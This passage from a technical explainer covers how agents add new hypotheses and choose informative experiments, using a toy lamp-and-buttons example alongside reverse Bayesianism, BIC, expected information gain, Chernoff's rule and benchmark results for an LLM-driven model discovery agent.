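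This menu can produce a new variable, but perhaps not the one in world 4. The agent would need a factor with the states "rested" and "not rested" that changes when the agent presses B and changes back a minute later. A new factor on the menu has only one path, on which nothing changes, so the agent would have to add the factor first and its changes afterwards. If each edit has to improve the score on its own, the search may stop before the second edit. Friston and colleagues also note that an agent can learn how states change only if it receives the data in the order the process generated them. The agent could not discover the effect of rest from shuffled records of B.

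A language model can suggest variables that no designer listed in advance. Asked why B failed so often, it might suggest overheating, a sticking contact or a low battery. But it can add only the explanations it generates, and only in the required form. In one of Murphy's tests, the language model had to write its proposals as restricted arithmetic expressions with at most six hidden states and 12 adjustable numbers.

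| Source of new worlds | What it can add | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Spare hidden states | More causes of a familiar kind | New kinds of variable |
| New component below a threshold | A new mapping for a known structure | A new structure |
| Unknown events | A cause that no known event explains | Triggers the agent has no terms to describe |
| Fixed menu of edits | Models that a series of edits can build | Models that need other edits, or whose early steps score badly |
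| Language model | Variables and formulas that nobody listed | Ideas it does not propose or the required format excludes |

### How the Model Discovery Agent works

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna in the main experiments, only to propose models. Conventional numerical methods do all the fitting, scoring and forecasting. The agent repeats these steps:

1. Choose the experiment on which its current models disagree most, and run it.
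2. Check how well the best model predicts the results.
3. If the error is too large, ask the language model for new models.
4. Fit all the models to all the data and give each a weight.
5. Discard the models with the lowest weights if there are too many.

For a single measurement *y* and a prediction *ŷ*, the error in step 2 is

$$r = \frac{|y - \hat y|}{\max(|y|,\, c)}$$

where *c* is a small constant that stops the ratio becoming enormous when *y* is close to zero. The agent can combine the new error with those from earlier experiments by taking the median. This prevents one freak result from triggering a search, but it can also delay a necessary one. If the errors are 2%, 3%, 4% and 60%, the median is 3.5%, which would pass a 5% threshold even if the last experiment was the only one that tested the model's weak point. In the chemistry tests, the agent used errors from its previous fit,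 so a surprising result might not prompt new proposals until one round later.

After adding models, the agent refits them and can repeat the check. This second check is lenient, like the predictive checks that update on the data first.

In the chemistry and glucose tests, the agent scored its models with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC}_m = N \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}_m}{N}\right) + C_m \ln N$$

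Here *N* is the number of measurements, RSS is the sum of the model's squared errors, scaled by the expected noise, and *C* is the number of values the agent can adjust to fit the data. Lower scores are better, and a model's weight is proportional to *e*^(−BIC/2). Each extra adjustable value therefore divides the weight by √*N*. With 25 measurements, adding a value raises the weight only if it makes the data more than five times as probable.

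The chemistry version keeps up to 24 models. If one has more than 90% of the weight and a median error of at most 5%, the agent cuts the pool to six. This saves computing time but may discard a model that later data would have supported. The agent can recover that model only if the language model proposes it again.

### How well it did

Murphy's first benchmark, ChemBench, contains 57 simulated enzyme reactions. The agent controls seven conditions, such as temperature, acidity and chemical concentrations, and has to find a formula that predicts the reaction rate under new conditions. It starts with three measurements, nine standard formulas and up to 12 more formulas from the language model, then chooses 22 further measurements. The main comparison is with LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an evolutionary search for formulas.

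With 25 measurements, the Model Discovery Agent's formulas were accurate enough to pass in 78.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab. In the runs where LLM-AutoSciLab produced a usable formula at every stage, the Model Discovery Agent's squared error was about 0.35% of LLM-AutoSciLab's. Murphy had first corrected a flaw in how LLM-AutoSciLab chose between formulas. The Model Discovery Agent also beat language models that predicted the rates directly from the data without writing down a formula.

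A second comparison tested whether the agent needed new models. One version could use only the nine standard formulas, and the other could also use formulas proposed by the language model. Both passed every run on the nine reactions that the standard formulas describe. On the other 48, the version with proposals had a pass rate 39.6 percentage points higher after 15 measurements. This is strong evidence that a larger set of models helped, but it does not show how much of the gain came from responding to prediction errors, because the language model also supplied formulas at the start.

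The later step did work in one run. After the sixth measurement, a poor fit prompted new proposals, and the pool grew from nine formulas to 14. It shrank to six after the eighth measurement. After the 15th, the fit was poor again, so three new formulas replaced three old ones. The error fell sharply when the agent adopted one of the new formulas.

The agent did worse than LLM-AutoSciLab on a reaction whose rate rises as a power of the starting material's concentration, without levelling off. After 15 measurements, the agent had chosen a formula that levels off at high concentrations, and its error was more than twice the passing limit. LLM-AutoSciLab found a power law and passed. The true formula was simpler than the agent's, so being able to propose elaborate mechanisms didn't guarantee that the agent would find a simple one.

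The second benchmark, GlucoseBench, simulates 30 people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator has 13 hidden variables for each patient, but the agent gets only noisy readings of glucose and insulin. The agent starts with two six-hour episodes, chooses four more by varying meals and insulin doses, and then predicts the effects of 12 new combinations. It predicted glucose much better than the alternatives but tied with two simpler methods on insulin. Murphy attributes the tie to the insulin signal being easier to predict.

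For one patient, the best model after two episodes had four hidden variables. After the third episode, the agent adopted a proposal that added two more, one for the spread of insulin through the body and one for the delay in the glucose sensor. The earlier model had nothing like these variables, much as worlds 1 and 2 have nothing like world 4's rest period. However, the agent also started with four models of how the body processes meals and insulin. The language models that predicted directly did not have these, so the language model's proposals may not account for all of the agent's lead over them.

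In the third benchmark, NeuronBench, each of six simulated neurons has a standard set of ion channels and one extra mechanism. The agent sees 20 noisy voltage readings per experiment and predicts features such as the number of electrical spikes. Over the course of learning, versions of the agent that allowed for channels opening and closing at random had a fifth to a third of the error of versions that did not. But Murphy turned off later additions of models in this comparison, so it tests how well the agent scores models and gives little evidence about when it should add them.

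In a separate test with two candidate mechanisms, the wrong one scored better when the scoring left out the channels' random behaviour and that behaviour was strong enough. An agent can therefore think of the right world and still reject it because it has misjudged the noise.

### How much probability to give new worlds

Before adding worlds 3 and 4, the agent had odds of 64 to 1 on world 1 over world 2, based on its five presses of A. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, adding new worlds leaves the odds between the old ones unchanged. If the new worlds receive a total probability of *m*, the agent multiplies each old world's probability by 1 − *m*.

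Suppose the agent gives the new worlds 0.3 and splits it equally. Worlds 1 and 2 then share the remaining 0.7 at 64 to 1:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.985 | 0.689 |
| World 2 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| World 3 | not considered | 0.150 |
| World 4 | not considered | 0.150 |

The rule has the advantage that thinking of a new possibility and then ruling it out leaves the agent's other beliefs unchanged. If the agent later ruled out worlds 3 and 4, Bayes' rule would divide the remaining weights by 0.7 and restore the original ones.

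The main objection is that a discovery can change what the old evidence means. Suppose the agent learns that the box may contain a timer. If the timer was running during the five presses of A, it would have lit the lamp 80% of the time however well A worked. The agent could then learn nothing about A from four lights in five presses. If the agent thinks there was a 50% chance that the timer was running, the odds that A works 80% of the time rather than 20% fall from 64 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

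Reverse Bayesianism still holds in this example if the agent applies it only to complete worlds. Worlds 1 and 2 have no timer, so the odds between them are still 64 to 1. The odds on how well A works change because they now also depend on worlds with a timer. An agent that kept the old odds on how well A works would remain far too confident about A.

Christoph Becker and colleagues tested reverse Bayesianism in two experiments where participants encountered events they had not foreseen. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule, although they made familiar errors in ordinary Bayesian updating. This suggests that the rule is a reasonable first approximation of how people respond to unforeseen events. The experiments don't settle how people should respond when a discovery casts doubt on old evidence.

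Reverse Bayesianism also doesn't specify how much total probability the new worlds should receive. Friston and colleagues point out that giving equal prior probability to models with and without a new state assumes that the next observation is as likely to come from something new as from something familiar. This assumption becomes less plausible as the agent gains experience. A common alternative sets the chance of something new at 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* observations, which is 10% after nine observations and 1% after 99. Friston and colleagues also favour a new state if it strengthens the connection between the hidden states and what the agent observes.

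The Model Discovery Agent follows reverse Bayesianism automatically, because adding a model changes the normalizing total but not the scores of the existing models. But by default every model starts with the same prior weight, so the new models' share of that weight depends on how many the language model proposes. If it adds six models to a pool of six, the new ones start with half the total. The agent also reserves no weight for models that nobody has proposed.

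### Counting the same run twice

The 12 presses of B led the agent to think of worlds 3 and 4 and give them a combined weight of 0.3. If it then updated on those presses by Bayes' rule, the weight would rise to 0.98. But it would be counting the presses twice, first in setting the weight of 0.3 and again in the update, as if they were new evidence.

There is a case for the higher figure. If the agent had listed both worlds with these weights before it touched B, the run would have been fresh evidence and would have taken them to 98%. Data can support a theory that an agent thinks of later, if the agent can judge how plausible the theory would have seemed without the data. That is difficult here because the agent used the run to design the worlds. For example, it chose a 0.1 chance for world 3 after seeing one light in 12 presses.

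The more closely the agent fitted the new world to the run, the larger the problem. World 3 makes the run 129 times as probable as worlds 1 and 2 do. A world that allowed any chance between 0 and 1, as Laplace's rule does, would make it only 26 times as probable. If the agent looked at the run and then narrowed the range to between 0 and 0.2, the figure would rise to 101, and the evidence would appear almost four times as strong even though the agent had observed nothing new.

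The Model Discovery Agent has this problem because it scores each proposed model on the same data the language model was given before proposing it. In some tests, the language model also proposes a range for each adjustable value after receiving the data. Murphy acknowledges that narrowing a range around a good fit can inflate a model's score, and describes the weights as approximate guides to prediction. The benchmark results are more trustworthy than the weights because they come from experiments that neither the language model nor the fitting procedure had used.

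As a precaution, Murphy suggests that the agent could either set ranges in advance from what is physically plausible or judge newly proposed ranges only on data collected afterwards. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, take the second approach with agents that use business software. In their example, assigning a piece of equipment to an employee also changes its priority, but the software does not report the change. A later transfer then breaks company policy. A language model reviews records of such failures and proposes hidden rules that might explain them. A second agent tests each rule with new actions in a fresh copy of the environment, then accepts it, revises it or leaves it unresolved. Only accepted rules go into the store that guides later work.

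In the box example, the agent loses little by waiting for fresh evidence. Suppose it starts from the weights in the table, keeps pressing B, and sees ten more failures. The probability of this is 35% in each of worlds 3 and 4, and about 0.1% in worlds 1 and 2. The agent therefore raises the combined weight of the new worlds from 30% to 99%, this time using evidence it had not used to invent them.

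### Limiting invented explanations

An agent that can invent worlds freely can always find one that fits, such as a world with a separate adjustable chance for each of the 12 presses. A complexity penalty counters this by lowering a world's score for each adjustable chance it has. With 12 presses, BIC divides the score by √12, or about 3.5, for each one.

| Adjustable chances | Best fit, relative to worlds 1 and 2 | Score after the penalty |
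|---|---|---|
| One for every press of B | 131 | 38 |
| One for rested presses and one for the rest | 144 | 12 |
| Twelve, one for each press | 4,096 | 1/729 |

The world that fits perfectly now scores far below the two that the agent had already rejected. Separating presses after a rest from the others improves the fit too little to justify a second adjustable probability. This may change once the agent has seen more than one such press.

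BIC is an approximation for large amounts of data, and 12 presses is a small sample. The exact calculation for a single chance that could be anywhere between 0 and 1 gives 26 instead of 38. This calculation needs no separate penalty, because it averages over all the chances the world allows, and most of them predict the run badly. The Model Discovery Agent sometimes adds a penalty anyway. In its main NeuronBench tests, it divided a model's prior weight by *e*², or about 7.4, for each adjustable value.

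BIC penalizes a world only for its adjustable values. Worlds 3 and 4 have none, because the agent wrote the chances into them after seeing the run, so BIC would not penalize them. It also doesn't penalize an agent for trying hundreds of formulas and keeping the one that happened to fit. Fixing the total probability for new worlds helps with this. If all new worlds have to share 0.3, an agent that proposes 30 of them can give each only 0.01 on average.

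Da Costa and colleagues state the general principle for active inference: an agent should expand its model only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity. They measure complexity by how far the agent must move its beliefs from their starting point to explain the data. A larger model is therefore not always more complex, because small adjustments to many states may add up to less than large adjustments to a few.

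The agent can also simplify a model it already has, which Da Costa and colleagues call Bayesian model reduction. Let *P*(ν) be the model's starting beliefs about some quantity ν, such as B's chance, and let *P̃*(ν) be a simpler set of starting beliefs. After observations *o*, the agent can compare the two without fitting the simpler model separately:

$$\ln \tilde P(o) - \ln P(o) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{P(\nu \mid o)}\!\left[\frac{\tilde P(\nu)}{P(\nu)}\right]$$

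The right-hand side averages the ratio of the simpler model's starting probabilities to the full model's, weighted by the full model's probabilities after the observations. Suppose the full model allows any chance for B between 0 and 1, and the simpler one allows only chances up to 0.2. The ratio is 5 below 0.2, where the simpler model puts all its probability, and zero above it. After the 12 presses, the full model gives a 77% probability to chances below 0.2, so the average is 5 × 0.77, or about 3.8. The simpler model therefore gave the run 3.8 times the probability that the full one did.

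The agent got the same gain earlier by narrowing the range after looking at the run, and the same warning applies. Reduction is safest when the simpler model was an obvious candidate beforehand, such as one in which B always has a 0.5 chance. Here the formula gives 1/26, so the agent should keep the more flexible model. Da Costa and colleagues also suggest using reduction to merge a newly learned concept with similar ones, which frees its hidden state for the next thing the agent can't explain.

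## Choosing the observation that best separates the worlds

After ten more failures of button B, worlds 3 and 4 share 99% of the agent's weight equally. They differ only in B's chance of lighting the lamp after a minute's rest, which is 0.1 in world 3 and 0.5 in world 4, so more quick presses will never separate them. If several other observations could, the agent needs a measure of how much each would help.

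### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a measure in 1956, for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. It uses *entropy*, the average surprise of something the agent is unsure about:

$$H = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x)$$

Two equally likely worlds have an entropy of 1 bit. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.722 bits. The *expected information gain* of an action *a* is the average amount by which its result will reduce the entropy of the worlds:

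$$\text{gain}(a) = H(W) - \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, H(W \mid o, a)$$

Here *W* is the unknown world and *o* is a possible result. If worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely, either result of pressing A leaves weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the press reduces uncertainty by 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. This is also the average Bayesian surprise from the press, as Itti and Baldi define it.

The agent can get the same number by starting from the result instead of the worlds:

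$$\text{gain}(a) = H(O \mid a) - \sum_w P(w)\, H(O \mid w, a)$$

The term *H*(*O* | *a*) measures how unpredictable the result *O* is to the agent. The sum measures how unpredictable the result would still be, on average, if the agent knew which world was actual. The two formulas agree because each equals the entropy of the world plus the entropy of the result, minus their joint entropy.

| Worlds in doubt | Action | Entropy of the result | Average entropy within each world | Expected gain in bits |
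|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Press A | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 1 and 2 | Press B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Press B at once | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Press B after a minute's rest | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

An unpredictable result is therefore not enough to tell worlds apart. With worlds 1 and 2, the result of pressing B is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even to someone who knows which world is actual. All the uncertainty is noise, so the subtraction removes it. The result of a rested press is more predictable, but some of its uncertainty comes from not knowing which world is actual.

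The gain from repeating an action usually shrinks. After one press of A, a second yields an average of only 0.182 bits. This average gain is never negative, but a single result can leave the agent less certain. For example, if A lights the lamp once and then fails, the weights return from 0.8 and 0.2 to one half each.

The number of rested presses the agent needs is easier to work out from the odds. A light after a rest is five times as probable in world 4 as in world 3, and a failure is 1.8 times as probable in world 3 as in world 4. The average evidence per press for the true world is the KL divergence between the two predictions. If world 3 is true, this is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 − 0.1 × log₂ 5 = 0.53 bits. If world 4 is true, it is 0.5 × log₂ 5 − 0.5 × log₂ 1.8 = 0.74 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 require 4.32 bits, so the agent needs about eight presses in world 3 and about six in world 4.

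### Box and Hill's criterion for rival mechanisms

Scientists often have several rival mechanisms that predict a continuous quantity, such as the rate of a chemical reaction. Calculating the expected gain then requires an integral over every possible measurement, which can be difficult. Box and Hill avoided this in 1967 by using an upper bound:

$$D(a) = \sum_{i<j} P(i)\,P(j)\,\left[\text{KL}_a(i \,\|\, j) + \text{KL}_a(j \,\|\, i)\right]$$

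KL_*a*(*i* ‖ *j*) is the average evidence that action *a* gives for world *i* over world *j* if *i* is true. The sum covers every pair of worlds and gives most weight to pairs in which both are plausible. If the measurement errors are normally distributed with the same variance in every world, the term in brackets is the squared difference between the two worlds' predictions divided by that variance, in nats. The criterion therefore favours measurements for which the predictions of plausible worlds differ widely relative to the noise.

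For a rested press of B, *D* is 0.317 bits, about twice the true gain. That doesn't matter if *D* ranks the available actions correctly, but Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, warn that it may not. *D* can favour an experiment that gives a lot of information about a hypothesis the agent has almost ruled out. For example, if a world with a weight of 1% predicts a reading ten standard deviations away from what all the others predict, taking that reading scores 1.43 bits, more than twice the 0.6 bits for pressing A when worlds 1 and 2 are equally likely. But the reading's true gain can't exceed 0.08 bits, the entropy of whether the improbable world is true.

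The criterion can still work much better than choosing experiments at random. *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination* reports 500 simulated tests with four models of a chemical reaction, one of which generated the data. Box and Hill's method eliminated all the wrong models in 86.4% of tests, after an average of 2.6 additional experiments. Choosing experiments at random, but judging the models the same way, eliminated them all in 59.0% of tests, after an average of 3.4.

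Box and Hill's method also discarded the true model in 13.6% of tests. In a different method, from Buzzi-Ferraris and colleagues, experiments continue until only one model passes a test of whether it fits the data. This method discarded the true model in 5.0% of tests, but 30.8% ended without a clear answer. An investigator who can leave the question open may prefer it.

### Rivals that can adjust to the data

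Worlds 3 and 4 make fixed predictions, but many models have values that the investigator can adjust. Such a model may account for a result that seemed to count against it. Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, gives an example with two curves that chemists might fit to the same reaction:

$$\frac{V_0\,x}{K_0 + x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_1\left(1 - e^{-K_1 x}\right)$$

Suppose the exponential curve is correct, with *V*₁ and *K*₁ both equal to 1. The closest curve of the other kind has *V*₀ = 1.22 and *K*₀ = 0.91, and the two differ most at *x* = 0.3. If these values are fixed, all the measurements should be taken at that point. With 20 measurements, an error variance of 0.01 and a 10% false alarm rate, the test then detects the difference 73% of the time. But if *V*₀ can change, lowering it to about 1.05 makes the two curves equal at *x* = 0.3, so no number of measurements there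 could separate them.

*T-optimality*, which Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975, allows for this by letting the rival refit itself to whatever design the investigator chooses:

$$\max_{\xi} \; \min_{\theta_0} \; \sum_x \xi(x)\,\left[\eta_1(x) - \eta_0(x, \theta_0)\right]^2$$

Here ξ(*x*) is the share of measurements at *x*, η₁ is the prediction of the model assumed to be true, and η₀ is the rival model's prediction with adjustable values θ₀. The best design leaves the largest gap between the two predictions when θ₀ is chosen to make that gap as small as possible. López-Fidalgo and colleagues extended this in 2007 to data with non-normal errors by replacing the squared difference with the KL divergence.

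To apply the KL version to the lamp, suppose world 4 is true and its rival is an adjustable version of world 3, in which B has the same chance on every press but the agent can choose that chance to fit the results. If the agent always rests B first, setting the chance to 0.5 makes the rival's predictions match world 4's. The best design rests B before 46% of the presses. The closest rival then has a chance of about 0.285, and each press gives an average of 0.148 bits of evidence against it. A rested press gives 0.74 bits against the original world 3, so the adjustable version takes far more presses to rule out.

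T-optimality works better when the rival models have adjustable values, but the investigator must decide in advance which model to treat as true and what its values are. A simpler method, published by Hunter and Reiner in 1965, fits both models to the data so far and takes the next measurement where their predictions differ most. It doesn't require the investigator to choose a true model, but it uses only the current fits and doesn't account for how the models will be refitted after the new result. Both methods, like Box and Hill's, also assume that one of the models is right, which a later section covers.

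### Chernoff's sequential rule

An agent that needs to be very sure of its answer can use a rule that the statistician Herman Chernoff devised for deciding which hypothesis is true with as few observations as possible. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, state it for any number of worlds:

1. Find the world *i* that best fits the results so far.
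2. Assume that *i* is true and find the mix of actions that gives the most evidence against its hardest rival. If *q*(*a*) is the probability of choosing action *a*, the mix solves

$$\max_{q} \; \min_{j \neq i} \; \sum_a q(a)\, \text{KL}_a(i \,\|\, j)$$

3. Draw the next action at random from this mix.
4. Stop when the data are at least 1/*c* times as probable under the best-fitting world as under any other, where *c* is a small number chosen in advance.

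For example, suppose world 4 fits best but the agent still wants to rule out both world 3 and world 1, in which B always works half the time. If world 4 is true, the average evidence in bits is:

| Action | Against world 3 | Against world 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Press B after a rest | 0.737 | 0 |
| Press B at once | 0 | 0.531 |

Neither action alone is enough, because each gives no evidence against one of the rivals. The best mix rests B before 42% of the presses and gives an average of 0.31 bits of evidence per press against each rival. The agent should therefore reach odds of 20 to 1 over both in about 14 presses.

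As *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) explains, Chernoff proved that the rule's excess cost, as a fraction of the lowest possible cost, shrinks to zero as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. He assumed that every action helps to separate every pair of worlds, which is false in the table above. Nitinawarat and colleagues remove this assumption by having the agent occasionally choose at random among all its actions.

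They also show why it helps to choose each action based on earlier results. In their example, an event affects one of three locations, and an agent can read one sensor at a time. The sensor at the affected location gives a reading of 1 with a small probability ε, and the others with probability 1 − ε. The agent always reads the sensor at the location it currently thinks most likely. With ε = 0.1, their formulas imply that, for the same accuracy, this strategy takes at least 24% fewer readings in the long run than the best schedule fixed in advance.

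The rule's main weakness is at the start, when the best-fitting world may be wrong. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, acknowledges that the rule relies as heavily on an estimate from a few observations as on one from many. Meeter and colleagues measured the effect by simulating a search for the one odd coin in a group. With three coins, Chernoff's rule needed an average of 201 tosses, compared with 140 for Box and Hill's. Chernoff's rule tossed the two coins other than the leading candidate equally often, and a modified version that always tossed the second most likely candidate needed 115.

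In another set of simulations, the odd coin came up heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. Following either Chernoff's rule or Box and Hill's meant tossing the coin most likely to be the odd one. With 12 coins, this took about 6,060 tosses, compared with 24,206 when coins were chosen at random. So either rule can avoid most of the tosses when there are many possibilities. Chernoff's has the stronger guarantee for an agent that will collect a lot of data, while Box and Hill's may be safer for one that expects to decide after a few observations.

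### Finding a fault in a device

Engineers face a similar choice when a device fails and they have to decide where to measure. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes the General Diagnostic Engine, a program that keeps a list of the combinations of faulty components that could explain the failure. It chooses the measurement expected to leave the lowest entropy over that list. It needs only a model of the device and the probability that each component will fail.

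Suppose a signal passes through four components in a row, exactly one of which is broken. The chances that it is the first, second, third or fourth are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. Checking the signal after the second component yields 0.81 bits of information on average, while checking it after the first yields 1 bit. An engineer who always chooses the check with the highest expected information will start after the first component and need an average of 1.75 checks, whereas one who starts after the second will always need two.

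An engineer who knew which component was broken could predict the result of every check with certainty. The results contain no noise, so the most unpredictable check is also the most informative. Choosing the most unpredictable check is safe when the measurements are reliable and the device's parts behave predictably, but it would fail for the lamp.

If several components can fail together, the list of possible diagnoses may become too long to use. Siddiqi and Huang, who evaluate a diagnosis by the number of measurements it takes, note that the list can grow exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components that can each be working or broken have more than a million combinations.

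Engineers can also change the device before measuring it. Vatcheva, de Jong and Mars, in *Selection of Perturbation Experiments for Model Discrimination*, choose changes that help tell apart competing models of a weight on a spring. Each model predicts a range for how much the size of the oscillation will change. For three of the models, removing almost all friction has an expected information gain of only 0.018 nats, because the predicted ranges overlap heavily. Increasing the mass has an expected gain of 0.125 nats, about seven times as much.

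### Choosing which examples to label

In *active learning*, a machine-learning system chooses which examples a person should label. It usually has far too many possible rules to list, so it can't calculate the expected gain exactly. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, use a sample instead. They train a committee of models on the same data and ask for the label on which the members disagree most. If *V*(*y*) of the *C* members predict label *y* for an example *x*, one measure of their disagreement is the entropy of the vote:

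$$\text{disagreement}(x) = -\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C} \log_2 \frac{V(y)}{C}$$

Suppose the system has to find a threshold between 0 and 1, below which every label is 0 and above which every label is 1. It knows that 0.3 has label 0 and 0.7 has label 1. Four committee members fit these labels, with thresholds at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65.

| Example | Votes for 0 | Votes for 1 | Disagreement in bits |
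|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The system requests the label for 0.5. If the label is 1, the threshold must be between 0.3 and 0.5, which rules out two members. The system then replaces them with models that fit the new label and repeats the process.

If every query halves the range, ten queries reduce a range of 1 to about 0.001, while ten random examples leave it at about 0.17 on average. Seung and colleagues found a similar pattern in two simple learning problems. Errors fell slowly with random examples, because the information from each one shrank towards zero, but fell exponentially with the committee's queries, which stayed informative. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved that a committee of two can be enough for the error to fall exponentially, provided that the system picks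 informative queries from a stream of random examples and the average information per query stays above some positive minimum.

Counting votes works only if the labels contain little noise. Suppose worlds 1 and 2 form a committee and each votes by simulating a press of B. They will disagree half the time, even though the press can't separate them. The remedy is to have each member give a probability and measure how far its forecast is from the committee's average:

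$$\frac{1}{C} \sum_{m=1}^{C} \text{KL}\left(p_m \,\|\, \bar p\right)$$

For B, both members give 0.5, so the disagreement is zero. For A, the disagreement is 0.278 bits, the same as the expected information gain. In general, the formula estimates that gain when the members are a fair sample of the worlds the agent considers plausible.

### When observations have different costs

The methods so far ignore differences in the time and resources that observations require, but a rested press of B takes a minute and an immediate one takes a second. *Anomaly Detection via Learning-Based Sequential Controlled Sensing* (2023) describes a problem this can cause for an agent that may monitor any number of processes at once. Monitoring all of them gives the most information at each step, so Chernoff's rule does so every time. The agent then reaches a decision quickly but takes many measurements.

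An obvious fix is to divide each action's information by its cost. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, show that this can fail when the agent has to rule out several rivals. It should instead divide the information from the whole mix of actions by the average cost of the mix:

$$\max_{q} \; \frac{\min_{j \neq i} \sum_a q(a)\, \text{KL}_a(i \,\|\, j)}{\sum_a q(a)\, c_a}$$

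where *c_a* is the cost of action *a*.

The difference can be very large. In the earlier case, world 4 is true and the agent wants odds of 20 to 1 over worlds 1 and 3. The correct rule still lets B rest before 42% of the presses. The agent needs about six rested presses and about eight immediate ones, which together take about six minutes.

If the agent first divides the information from each press by the time the press takes, a rested press seems to provide very little evidence against world 3. Chernoff's rule then rests B before 98% of the presses to balance the evidence against the two rivals. The agent would need about 360 presses, or almost six hours, to make enough immediate presses to rule out world 1. When there is only one rival, the two methods choose the same action.

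Vershinin and colleagues also consider measurements whose duration varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose each attempt independently takes one second with 90% probability and 100 seconds otherwise. An agent that waits for every result needs 10.9 seconds per result on average, while one that cancels after one second and tries again needs about 1.1. If attempts usually took similar amounts of time, cancelling would waste the time already waited.

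### Looking several steps ahead

An agent that considers only its next action can miss a good plan. Suppose it has just pressed B, worlds 3 and 4 are equally likely, and it can either press a button or wait a minute. Pressing either button now is worth 0 bits, and so is waiting, because nothing happens during the wait. Waiting and then pressing B is worth 0.147 bits, but only an agent that looks two steps ahead will find this plan. The earlier calculations avoided this problem by treating a wait and a press as a single action.

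Chernoff suggests that this short-sightedness is why choosing the largest expected gain at every step is not always the best long-run policy, and compares it to climbing a hill. On some hills, a climber who always takes the best single step in the steepest direction closes only a third of the remaining gap to the top each time. The same climber could reach the top in two steps by alternating between two suitable step lengths, although the first step may look worse.

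In principle, an agent can find the best plan by considering every possible sequence of results and working backwards from the end. Chernoff reports that this has been effective for only a few simple problems. As a compromise, the agent can look two steps ahead, or ask whether repeating some action several times would be better than stopping now.

That question matters when an agent wants information for a decision. Suppose the agent must act on either world 3 or world 4, and the odds are 6 to 1 in favour of world 3. A single rested press can't change its choice, because even a light would leave world 3 ahead by 6 to 5. But two lights would put world 4 ahead by 25 to 6. Allowing up to two presses raises the agent's chance of choosing correctly from 85.7% to 88.4%. If a mistake wastes 100 minutes, this saves 2.7 minutes on average. The test takes only about 1.2 minutes on average, because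 the agent needs the second press only if the first lights the lamp. The test is therefore worth running, but an agent that considered one press at a time would stop too early.

Information can also be useless for the decision an agent faces. An agent that will only ever press A has no practical reason to separate worlds 3 and 4, even though a rested press of B would have an expected information gain of 0.147 bits. Expected information gain is most useful when the agent doesn't yet know what it will use its knowledge for.

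### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to continue until the results are sufficiently more probable in one world than in the other. If the agent stops when they are 20 times as probable in world 3 as in world 4, or the reverse, Ville's inequality limits the chance of a wrong answer to 5%, provided that one of the two worlds is true.

How far ahead one world must be before the agent stops depends on how bad a mistake would be. Chernoff recommends stopping when the expected loss from deciding now is about as large as the loss from making another observation. If a mistake is as bad as having to make 20 rested presses, the agent should stop at odds of roughly 20 to 1. If it is as bad as having to make 1,000, the agent should continue to about 1,000 to 1. In world 3, reaching these higher odds takes only about 19 presses, compared with eight for 20 to 1, because the odds grow exponentially.

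Some mistakes may also be worse than others. Nitinawarat and colleagues give a rule with a separate threshold for choosing each world. Suppose worlds 3 and 4 start with equal weights. To keep the overall chance of wrongly choosing world 4 below 1%, and of wrongly choosing world 3 below 5%, the agent should require odds of 50 to 1 before choosing world 4 but only 10 to 1 before choosing world 3.

An agent may also have to stop without an answer. The procedure that Vatcheva and colleagues describe ends when one model's probability passes a threshold, when no experiments are left, or when the results have ruled out every model. In the last case, the agent has to look for new worlds.

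### A language-model agent that chooses where to look

*Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies expected information gain to agents that search for objects in simulated homes. A language model writes general hypotheses about the home, such as that mugs are often near the sink, and the agent turns these into a probability for each place it could check. For each place, the language model predicts what the agent might see there and how the agent's beliefs would change. The agent then checks the place with the largest expected drop in entropy and updates its beliefs using what it actually sees. The method requires no additional training.

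On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, the agent succeeded 76.0% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 60.5% for the best alternative method. With GPT-4, it succeeded 90.0% of the time, second to a method called ReflAct at 93.3%. These are older models, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the success rates.

To find out what information gain contributed, Bae and colleagues removed parts of the agent:

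| Method of choosing where to look | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random unexplored place | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| Most likely place, without updating beliefs | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| Most likely place, with updated beliefs | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| Tree search, with updated beliefs | 85.0% | 14.7 |
| Largest expected information gain, with updated beliefs | 87.4% | 13.8 |

Choosing by information gain raised the success rate by 5 percentage points over checking the most likely place, but took about two more steps. The difference may be modest partly because the two methods often lead to the same choice. If a check reveals only whether the object is there, and no place has a probability above one half, the most likely place is also the most informative one to check. Information gain helps more when checking one place also reveals something about others. For example, a drawer full of cutlery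 suggests where the mugs might be.

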